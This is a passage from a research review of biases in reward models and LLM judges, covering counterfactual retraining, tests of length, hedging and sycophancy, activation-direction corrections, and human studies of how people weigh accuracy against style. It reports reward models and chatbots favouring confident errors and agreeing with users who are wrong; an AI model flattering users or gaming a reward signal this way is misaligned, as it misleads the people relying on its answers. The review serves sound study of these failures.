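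Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, which measures general accuracy, barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
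| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from jargon and vagueness, the only two attributes whose intervals exclude zero. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples, although both sets of results come from the same pairs.

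The method lowers the value a reward model places on an attribute whether or not people dislike that attribute. The reward models already favored lists about as often as people did, and retraining pushed them about 10 points below people. A developer needs human judgments before using the method, to decide which attributes to correct, and has to stop once the reward model's skew matches people's. When the researchers combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the skew for jargon fell to just over 23 percent, close to people's 20.9. The skew for length fell only to 45.2 percent, well above people's 33.7.

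GPT-4o produced both the training and test pairs, using the same rewriting instructions. In the training pairs, only the losing response was a rewrite, so a reward model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's style instead of the attribute. That shortcut would not help much on the test, where both versions are rewrites. But the results do not show whether the correction also works on other writers' jargon or vagueness.

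Any additional training might also improve a reward model, whatever the new pairs contain. To test this, He and colleagues trained one copy of each of three reward models on counterfactual pairs and another on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that measure resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs | Counterfactual pairs |
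|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |

Ordinary pairs account for more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench, while counterfactual pairs account for most of it on JudgeBiasBench. The third reward model, a Skywork model that started with higher scores, improved by only about one point on each benchmark. Bharadwaj and colleagues' study had no similar control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from their counterfactual pairs.

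He and colleagues chose what to correct by having their explanation model search 50 response pairs for suspicious patterns. It found six, including padding, overly formal wording and restating details from the user's question. Another was adding precise uncertainty ranges, which can make an answer look more credible than it is. But a user deciding whether to rely on a forecast may want such a range, and He and colleagues did not ask people whether they valued it before training the reward models against it.

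## Correctness set against length, hedging and agreement

An edited pair can show that a reward model favors longer answers, but not whether that preference is strong enough to outweigh an error. To find out, researchers need pairs in which the correct answer has the less favored style. Several experiments from 2026 use such pairs or have people rate answers that differ in both accuracy and style.

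### Long and short answers to arithmetic problems

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Math suits a test of length against correctness because a writer can pad a solution without changing whether it is right. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each correct version scored higher than the incorrect solution.

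| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The OpenAssistant model dates from 2023 and is apparently the one SEAL analyzed after the model was trained on HH-RLHF. It did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long, so its high score in the second column reflects a preference for length rather than an ability to check arithmetic. The four newer models penalized the verbose version. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

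Both columns use the same incorrect answer, so the difference between them measures the effect of about 306 extra words on a correct answer. Converting the win rates to log-odds, and assuming that every extra word has the same effect, gives a rough trade-off rate. About 370 words of padding would cancel the advantage of being correct in the AllenAI model, and about 920 would in Skywork Llama. Extra words count against a correct answer here, unlike in the imaginary conjoint study, where they made up for an error. The log-odds depend on how much score differences vary between problems, so the trade-off rate is meaningful only if that variation is about equal in the two comparisons.

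A full design would include a fourth version, a verbose incorrect answer. Without it, the test cannot show whether padding lowers the score of a wrong answer by the same amount. If it does, the reward model penalizes length regardless of correctness and would still rank a long correct solution above a long incorrect one. But if padding lowers the scores of only correct answers, perhaps because the key steps are harder to find, it makes the model worse at recognizing correct work. Adjusting for length could fix the first problem but not the second. The expansions may also contain new mistakes, and each answer is rewritten only once, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues use to cancel side effects.

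On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, including the newer models that penalized padding. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for OpenAssistant's. A hedonic regression on length alone would therefore have suggested that the newer models reward long answers. The prompts differ from those used to test padding, and longer answers in benchmarks and arenas may also be more complete, which padded solutions are not.

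### A two-by-two test of hedging

Fein and colleagues' test of hedging does include all four combinations. They took questions from four benchmarks of math, reasoning and general knowledge, and paired each with a correct or an incorrect answer. The answer was either stated directly or introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". With C for correct, I for incorrect and U for expressed uncertainty, they argue that the scores should follow this order:

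r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A direct answer is best if it is right, but an error does less harm when it comes with a warning. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of an incorrect one. A reward model that gives hedging the same value everywhere cannot do both. It needs an interaction between correctness and hedging, like the one between errors and cautions in the worked conjoint study. Researchers can measure this interaction by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers, each with and without hedging.

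The table averages the results over the four benchmarks. The first two columns show how often a correct answer beat a direct incorrect one, and the last column compares two incorrect answers.

| Reward model | Direct correct beats direct incorrect | Hedged correct beats direct incorrect | Hedged incorrect beats direct incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
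| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In three of the five models, a hedged correct answer lost to a confident error more often than it won. A confident error also nearly always scored higher than the same error with a hedge, which is the reverse of the expected order (last column). The exception was the AllenAI model on the benchmark PlausibleQA, where the hedged error won 63 percent of the time.

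A reward model can follow the expected order only if it can identify the correct answer, so Fein and colleagues also split the questions by whether each model had ranked the direct answers correctly. The split made little difference to the penalty for hedging, which was close to fixed. In the three Skywork models, the direct version of a correct answer scored higher than the hedged version on 91 to 100 percent of the questions the model had ranked correctly, and on 79 to 100 percent of those it had ranked incorrectly.

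### Removing a direction from the activations

To correct these biases without retraining, Fein and colleagues changed the reward models' activations, the internal numbers that represent a prompt and response. They averaged the activations of many hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. The result is a direction, p, that runs from direct answers toward hedged ones. They then removed this direction from the activations of each new response, h:

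new h = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the response lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. It was 1, for complete removal, in most of the experiments. If the reward model's last layer is a plain weighted sum, so that its score is w·h, the formula becomes

new score = old score − α(p·h)(w·p)

Here w·p is the number of points the reward model adds or subtracts for each unit of the direction, so it acts as an internal valuation. The correction cancels the points the response gained or lost this way. The direction can also include anything else that differed on average between the two groups of examples, so the researchers kept the question and answer the same within each pair.

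Removing the hedging direction reduced the average penalty from 22.6 points to about zero. On average, the corrected models then scored the direct version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when they had not. The fixed penalty had apparently hidden this weaker signal about whether the answer was right.

The length correction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose answers from 25 points to about 6 in the AllenAI model, but the small improvement in Skywork Llama was not statistically significant. In the OpenAssistant model, the gap closed because accuracy on verbose answers fell to 47 percent, which left the model at about chance level on both kinds of answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point after either correction.

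Removing the confidence directions completely can also delete useful information. In another test, the researchers labeled correct answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured how each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it had answered the question correctly. Removing the directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B.

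### Why the correction fails for agreement

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer in a sentence added to the question. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so a later error could not be due to an inability to identify the correct answer. The table shows how often the model then gave the highest score to the response that agreed with the user.

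| Reward model | User suggests an incorrect answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal reward model would agree with 0 percent of wrong suggestions (first column) and 100 percent of correct ones (second column). The AllenAI model almost always agreed with a user who was right, but also agreed with more than half of the wrong suggestions. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no preference for sycophancy in their edited pairs, but those pairs mostly concerned opinions and tone, so the two results do not conflict.

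Removing the direction for agreement did not solve the problem. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, it cut Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, its agreement with users who suggested the right answer also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For the AllenAI model on math questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, while agreement with helpful ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

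Fein and colleagues explain that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, especially when the reward model would otherwise be wrong. The model should therefore value agreement highly in some cases and less in others, but subtracting a fixed amount lowers its value in both. For hedging, this subtraction left a useful interaction in place, but for agreement it also removed much of the useful part.

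### Errors that readers miss

Two studies from 2023 began to test how people weigh accuracy against style. One was Wu and Aji's experiment, which supplied the trade-off rates in the worked conjoint study. Its ratings imply that crowd workers would choose a 100-word answer with several major errors over a correct 50-word answer 58 percent of the time. Experts would do so 31 percent of the time, GPT-4 21 percent and Claude-1 40 percent.

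Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This markedly improved GPT-4's evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. This suggests that the crowd workers had missed many of the errors, because if they had noticed them and simply cared more about length, their separate accuracy ratings should have reflected them.

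In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. A different group marked ten types of error in the same texts. In a regression of the scores on these marks, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But crowd workers also marked the errors, and any factual errors they missed would make the estimated weight on factuality too low.

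A second experiment used hidden instructions to make responses more or less assertive. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 of the responses themselves. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more when the response was assertive. By the researchers' count, cautious responses had fewer factual errors than normal ones, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowd workers thought they had more. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although good answers may also sound more assertive.

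A much larger experiment measured people's reactions before and after they learned whether a chatbot's answer was correct. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the versions contained a serious mistake. For example, one recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer.

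On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, correctness raised the accuracy rating by 0.155 points and high confidence raised it by 0.15. A wrong answer with high confidence therefore seemed about as accurate as a correct one with low confidence.

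The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked them to rate the chatbot again. The gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94, and the gap in overall impression grew from 0.12 to 2.40. The confidence indicators no longer significantly affected average ratings, though trust fell most when an answer marked as highly confident was wrong.

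### Low valuation or low detection

A labeler can choose incorrect answers often either because they care little about correctness or because they miss errors. A labeler who notices every error but values correctness at only 0.3 chooses the correct answer 57 percent of the time. So does a labeler who notices just 15 percent of errors, values correctness at 4 when they notice one, and guesses otherwise, because 0.15 × 0.98 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.57. A logit would assign both labelers the same low valuation.

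For ratings, the relation is roughly

measured effect = value of a known error × (share who doubt the wrong answer − share who doubt the correct answer)

In Warren and colleagues' results, the gaps in trust and overall impression before the reveal were only 4 to 5 percent as large as the gaps afterward, so this calculation gives a difference in doubt of 4 to 5 percentage points. The estimate is crude because participants may have reacted strongly to the researchers having just announced the mistake, and because it counts doubt as all or nothing when some participants may have had partial doubts. Even so, the gaps grew so much after the reveal that indifference to accuracy cannot be the main reason the ratings were similar before it.

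The distinction matters to developers who want to improve a reward model. Giving labelers reference answers or time to check facts would help the second labeler but not the first, who would need different instructions. A reward model trained on the second labeler's choices may also learn to penalize only errors that people notice, such as absurd advice, and ignore wrong dates and doses. The average value it places on correctness would not show this difference.

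Reward models can also fail to recognize correct answers. The OpenAssistant model's 49.5 percent accuracy on concise math answers may come from an inability to recognize correct arithmetic rather than from giving it no weight. Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test largely rules out this explanation for its own results by keeping only questions the reward model could answer. On the 58 percent of these questions where the AllenAI model favored a mistaken user, agreement outweighed a correct answer the model could identify.

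### Correct answers, fabrications and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 Americans to rate a chatbot's answers to 18 general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, such as "I am unable to answer that question", and the rest were split evenly between correct and fabricated answers. The refusals were about the chatbot's ability to answer, not the danger of the request, so they aren't evidence of how people value safety.

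People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated correct answers about 0.75 points higher than fabricated ones, and fabricated answers about 1.6 points higher than refusals, a gap roughly twice as large. Explaining a refusal, for instance by citing conflicting information, raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were twice as frequent, the increase was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant.

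Participants noticed some of the fabrications, rating correct answers 0.82 points more accurate than fabricated ones. Nahar and colleagues therefore argue that people can prefer an answer to a refusal even when they recognize that the answer is less accurate. But the average accuracy rating was 3.50 overall and about 3.1 for fabricated answers, in the middle of the scale, so many participants probably believed them. The results do not show that people would choose an answer they knew to be false over an honest refusal. Testing that would require telling participants which answers were fabricated.

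The refusals also did not make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, and they did not significantly lower people's overall evaluation of it. A reward model trained on ratings of single responses would still learn to penalize "I am unable to answer" heavily.

### How much agreement people want

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared them with a baseline that had no special instructions. All four scored 53 to 54 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct one 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline, 44.7 percent for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

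Two hundred people each used one of these versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. The table shows how much lower they rated the objective version than each alternative, on five-point scales.

| Alternative to the objective version | Respect (95 percent interval) | Satisfaction (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.78 (−1.03 to −0.53) | −0.64 (−0.90 to −0.39) |
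| Mildly sycophantic | −0.71 (−0.97 to −0.44) | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) |
| Strongly sycophantic | −0.81 (−1.06 to −0.56) | −0.52 (−0.81 to −0.22) |

People also trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people each revised emails using feedback from one version, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

These ratings do not show how much accuracy people would give up for agreement. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants never saw the objective version's main advantage. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the instructions changed warmth and tone along with agreement. People may have disliked how the objective version disagreed, and might have accepted the same disagreement in gentler words. This is plausible because Isley and colleagues found that people liked receptive replies that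 kept the same verdict.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) examined what happens when people use such advice. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, including investing, sharing money and estimating probabilities. In each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if that argument supported the person's leaning. For a more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points.

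The baseline chatbot reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that such advice would push people further in the direction they already favored. In tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot also made people's decisions more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap. Agreement did influence people, but the baseline version supplied enough useful information to outweigh that influence.

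People rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference of borderline significance. By comparison, GPT-5.2, the newer of the two underlying models, scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness than GPT-4o.

The two studies are compatible if the value of added agreement depends on how agreeable the chatbot already is. Naveed and Fain found that approval fell when a chatbot was less agreeable than the default, but did not rise when it was more agreeable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, going beyond the default lowered approval slightly. Both results fit a curve in which approval rises with agreement up to roughly the default level, then flattens or declines. A regression with a single weight on agreement would miss this curve, and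 a reward model that kept adding points for agreement would push a chatbot past the level people like. The studies' tasks differed too much to estimate the curve.

### Where people and reward models can be compared

Hedging allows the closest comparison between people and reward models. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, low confidence lowered perceived accuracy about as much as an actual error did. In Fein and colleagues' tests, hedging canceled most or all of a correct answer's advantage in the four newer reward models. People and models both penalized uncertainty, by similar amounts relative to the penalty for an error. But people rated the accuracy of a single answer, usually with confidence shown outside the text, while the reward models scored one-sentence answers with the hedge in the wording. The similarity is consistent with reward models learning the penalty from labelers who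 mistake confidence for accuracy, though it doesn't prove they did, because none of the participants labeled the models' training data.

Even the direction of the length effect cannot be compared fairly between people and reward models, because the studies used different tasks and lengths. Crowd workers preferred 100-word answers to 50-word ones on general questions, while the newer reward models scored 477-word math solutions lower than 171-word ones. People might also penalize that much padding, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually chose the shorter version when the extra words added little.

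The tests of agreement gave the reward models questions with known answers and users who were clearly right or wrong, while Naveed and Fain's participants discussed matters of opinion. A direct comparison would show people the same suggested answers that Fein and colleagues used. Some participants would need to know the correct answer in advance, so that researchers could distinguish a preference for agreement from a failure to spot the mistake.

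## Attribute weights fitted to human and model judges

Two judges may choose different responses because they disagree about an attribute of the responses, such as which one is accurate, or because they agree on that but disagree about how much accuracy matters. A regression of choices on attributes can separate these explanations only if it includes each judge's own view of the attributes.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of people and language models, described pairs of chatbot responses by 29 properties and fitted the same regression to the choices of people and of 32 models. People were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness. People also favored responses that supported their own position and disliked those that admitted the model's limits.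 Models of similar size tended to have similar preferences, regardless of training method.

However, every judge's regression used the same description of each pair, so the low human weight on errors could mean either that people cared little about errors or that they overlooked many of them, as the participants in Warren and colleagues' study did.

### Asking each judge about 87 attributes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 LLM judges, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources, including HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2 and LMArena votes. Each judge chose the better response in every pair and, in separate calls, rated which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, warmth, factual accuracy and harmfulness.

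LLM judges sometimes favor a response because of its position, so the researchers asked about each attribute twice, once with the responses in each order. This took 182.7 million calls. They scored each judge's answers on an attribute as +1 if both were response A, −1 if both were B, and 0 if the answers conflicted or either was that there was no clear difference. They asked for the overall choice only once.

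They call the readings "perception" and the influence of each attribute on the overall choice "prioritization". To estimate the latter, they fit a separate logit to each judge's choices:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is one of the judge's readings, each w is a weight, and b measures any general tendency to choose A. The imaginary conjoint study used the same kind of formula, but the attributes here are the ones the judge perceived rather than the ones the writers put into the responses.

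### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on winners

When asked about attributes, two of the smallest judges picked the response shown second about 80 percent of the time. Among the other 19, two judges agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute readings when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9 percent when they chose different winners. For one pair of responses about home workouts, eight judges preferred A and 11 preferred B, but all 19 picked B as more specific, and the 18 with a consistent reading of insightfulness all picked A as more insightful.

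Cao and colleagues call this pattern "hidden consensus", but it comes partly from their rule of counting only consistent readings. When the winners differed, both judges had a consistent reading in only 22 percent of possible comparisons. The rule removes close calls, where judges are most likely to disagree. Using only the first reading of each attribute lowers agreement between judges who chose different winners to 69.5 percent. With first readings only, across all the pairs suitable for this comparison, judges agree on attributes 76.5 percent of the time and on winners 76.7 percent. The study therefore doesn't show that judges generally agree more on attributes than on winners. A fairer comparison would also ask for the overall choice in both orders.

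The average also gives more weight to attributes that are easy to compare. In pairs where the winners differed, two judges both had a consistent reading of verbosity 44 percent of the time, but of final-answer correctness only 10 percent of the time. Several attributes, including verbosity, elaboration, detail level and depth, also overlap, so the average partly counts the same agreement about length more than once.

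The figures for single attributes are more informative. The table includes all 21 judges.

| Attribute | Agreement when winners match | Agreement when winners differ |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Warmth | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

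Judges who prefer different responses still agree on which one is longer, warmer or more harmful. They agree much less on which one is correct, even though random guesses would match half the time. Agreement also tends to be lower on attributes that strongly predict choices, averaging 76.8 percent for the most influential quarter of attributes and 87.1 percent for the least influential quarter.

Disagreement about correctness could cause judges to choose different winners, or a judge might prefer a response for another reason and then regard it as the correct one. The wording of the question also seems to matter, because agreement on hallucination rate and agreement on factual accuracy differ by 25 points, even though the two measures should be nearly opposites. Judges may treat "factual accuracy" more like a general verdict on quality, but the study did not test this.

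### Different weights on the same readings

Each judge's fitted weights are stable. Cao and colleagues estimated them separately on two halves of the data and found reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between two different judges' weights was only 0.609. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since simulated judges with identical true weights had an average correlation of 0.944. A difference in scale cannot explain it either, because a correlation does not change when all of a judge's weights shrink by the same proportion.

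Judges appear to weight the same attributes differently. To test whether differences in the judges' readings explained the differences in their weights, the researchers replaced every judge's readings with the majority reading and fitted the weights again. The average correlation between judges was 0.575, and the logits predicted the judges' choices almost as well as before (82.0 percent, down from 82.2).

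With these shared readings, all 19 judges gave positive weight to correctness, but they ranked it differently. Gemma-4-31B's weight was 0.52 on following instructions and 0.33 on final-answer correctness, so an advantage in following instructions counted about 1.6 times as much. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Mistral Small's largest weight was on formatting. The effect of correctness is split among the 11 of 87 attributes that concern some form of it, so no single weight measures its full value.

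When two judges shared at least 20 consistent readings and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent when at least one reading conflicted. The judges may have weighted the attributes differently, or they may have been influenced by attributes without a consistent reading. Requiring 40 shared readings instead of 20 lowered the 14.5 percent figure to 7.5 percent, but it also changed which pairs were included.

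Another test suggests that how a judge perceives the attributes matters at least as much as how it weights them. Replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B reduced prediction accuracy from 82.2 to 79.9 percent, while replacing its readings of the attributes reduced it to 73.9 percent. Cao and colleagues caution that the two replacements differ in size, so the drops do not measure how much each source contributes to disagreement.

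The weights fitted to a model's judgments also may not describe the text it writes. According to *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), language models' preferences are closer to people's when the models evaluate text than when they generate it.

### Seven people and 23 cases

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 23 pairs of responses, including 21 on which the LLM judges had disagreed. The raters chose a winner and then compared the responses on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6 percent of the time and on the attribute comparisons 92.8 percent of the time.

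For one pair of answers about buying a stand mixer, all seven people found the first more concise and the second more vivid and better at storytelling, but three preferred the first, three preferred the second and one abstained. The high agreement on attributes is unlikely to come from raters adjusting their attribute ratings to justify the winner, which they chose first. Such adjustments would tend to make people who chose different winners disagree on attributes too.

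A more serious limitation is that the researchers selected pairs with easily visible differences and asked about only a few attributes in each, many of them descriptive, such as humor or directness. On the two control pairs, where everyone chose the same winner, agreement on attributes was lower, at 84.7 percent. The study shows that people can agree on attributes and still choose different winners, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

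The human and LLM majorities agreed on 54 of 55 attribute questions, but they preferred the same response in only 13 of the 22 pairs in which people had a majority winner. When a user greeted the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, both groups found the response that played along more creative. All six people who chose a winner preferred that response, while the LLM judges voted 12 to 9 for the one explaining that the chatbot was an AI. These results suggest that people and models may weigh attributes differently, but the study cannot compare their weights directly because 23 pairs are far too few to estimate human weights on 87 attributes.

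### Reweighting toward human labels

If a judge identifies the attributes well but weights them differently from the people it is supposed to represent, a developer can replace its weights, which Cao and colleagues call reweighting. They kept each judge's attribute readings, set aside its overall choices, and fitted 87 new weights to the preferred responses recorded in each source. They used three-quarters of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the recorded labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and it rose for all 21 judges.

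The largest gain, 29 points, came from RM-Bench. In the pairs the researchers used, the preferred response was always plain and the rejected one more elaborate, so the new weights could use length and formatting to tell them apart. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. Only nine of the 17 sources have human labels. The average across those nine rose from about 62.3 to 67.0 percent, with gains ranging from 0.1 points on HelpSteer2 to 16.5 on MT-Bench.

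The new weights may not explain all of the gain. A judge's original verdict comes from one call, but its reweighted verdict combines readings from up to 174. Combining many readings can remove noise and position bias even if the judge's priorities stay the same. The smallest judge, one of the two with severe position bias, gained the most (9.62 points). To isolate the effect of the new weights, the researchers could have compared them with weights fitted to the judge's own choices, using the same readings.

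The researchers compared reweighting with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters, and with a rubric, a list of criteria in the judge's prompt that named the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. The table shows four judges' agreement with the recorded labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
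| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Rubric with six attributes | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting with the same six | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning with few labels, probably because it has only 87 numbers to learn. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

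A rubric gives less control because it names the criteria but lets the judge decide how to weigh them. The rubric improved Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels, but the weights implied by the model's choices moved further from the target. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar problem when it asked judges for an overall preference and for preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while safety scores were nearly the same for most of the models being judged.

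Developers also have to decide which labels to imitate. Choosing the more verbose response matches 79 percent of the labels in Nectar, an AI-labeled dataset, but 27 percent in the benchmark PPE Best-of-K. Where human labelers overlooked factual mistakes, reweighting a judge to match their labels could make it disregard mistakes it had detected.

### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when an overall opinion influences ratings of separate attributes. For example, a reader who likes a warm answer may also rate it as more accurate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike.

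Such an effect would distort the fitted weights. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer response and then reports that it is more accurate. These reports would predict the judge's choices perfectly, so the regression would give accuracy a large weight even though it had no influence on the choices.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 LLM judges that scored student essays. When a judge gave several scores in one call, a common impression influenced them all. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges' halo was worse than trained human raters', though an earlier comparison in the study had suggested it might be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has judges assess one criterion at a time to limit halo.

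Cao and colleagues also used separate calls, but the judge still reads both complete responses each time and can form an overall opinion that affects its judgment of each attribute. This halo effect would lower agreement on attributes when judges choose different winners, so it cannot have created the hidden consensus, but it could explain why agreement on correctness falls so sharply in those cases.

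The shared readings partly check for halo, because they replace each judge's own impression with the majority's. With weights expressed relative to each judge's average, the weight on final-answer correctness fell from 4.29 to 3.26 and the penalty for harmfulness from 5.71 to 2.54, as expected if halo had inflated them. But the weight on calibration, meaning appropriate confidence, rose from 1.92 to 3.26, so halo cannot explain all the changes. Most judges may also share the same halo, which a majority reading would preserve.

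Counterfactual pairs would provide a stronger test. A researcher could make an answer warmer without changing its facts, then ask the judge which version is more accurate. If the judge favored the warmer version, its accuracy ratings would depend partly on tone. The researcher could also measure factual errors with a fact check instead of the judge's ratings.

### One weight for every situation

The logit gives each attribute the same weight for every prompt. When a user asked whether 1 + 1 was 11, one response treated the question as a joke and the other corrected the arithmetic. The relative value of humor and rigor here depends on whether the user was joking. Likewise, the value of a hedge depends on whether the answer is correct. Fitting separate weights for each source, as reweighting does, captures differences between datasets but not between prompts in the same dataset.

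Results on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, suggest that a weighted sum can discard useful information. Kimi K3's own verdicts matched 93.5 percent of the labels, but its reweighted verdicts matched 80.5 percent. There were only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so poor estimates may have contributed to the drop. A judge that solves the problem can also use the solution directly, while the sum gives a correct final answer a fixed number of points that other attributes can outweigh.

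The readings also record which response has more of an attribute, but not how much more. A response that is 20 words longer and one that is 500 words longer both count as +1 for verbosity, so the weights cannot show how many extra words make up for an error. The researchers had asked the judges how large each difference was but did not analyze their answers.

### Reward models give no attribute readings

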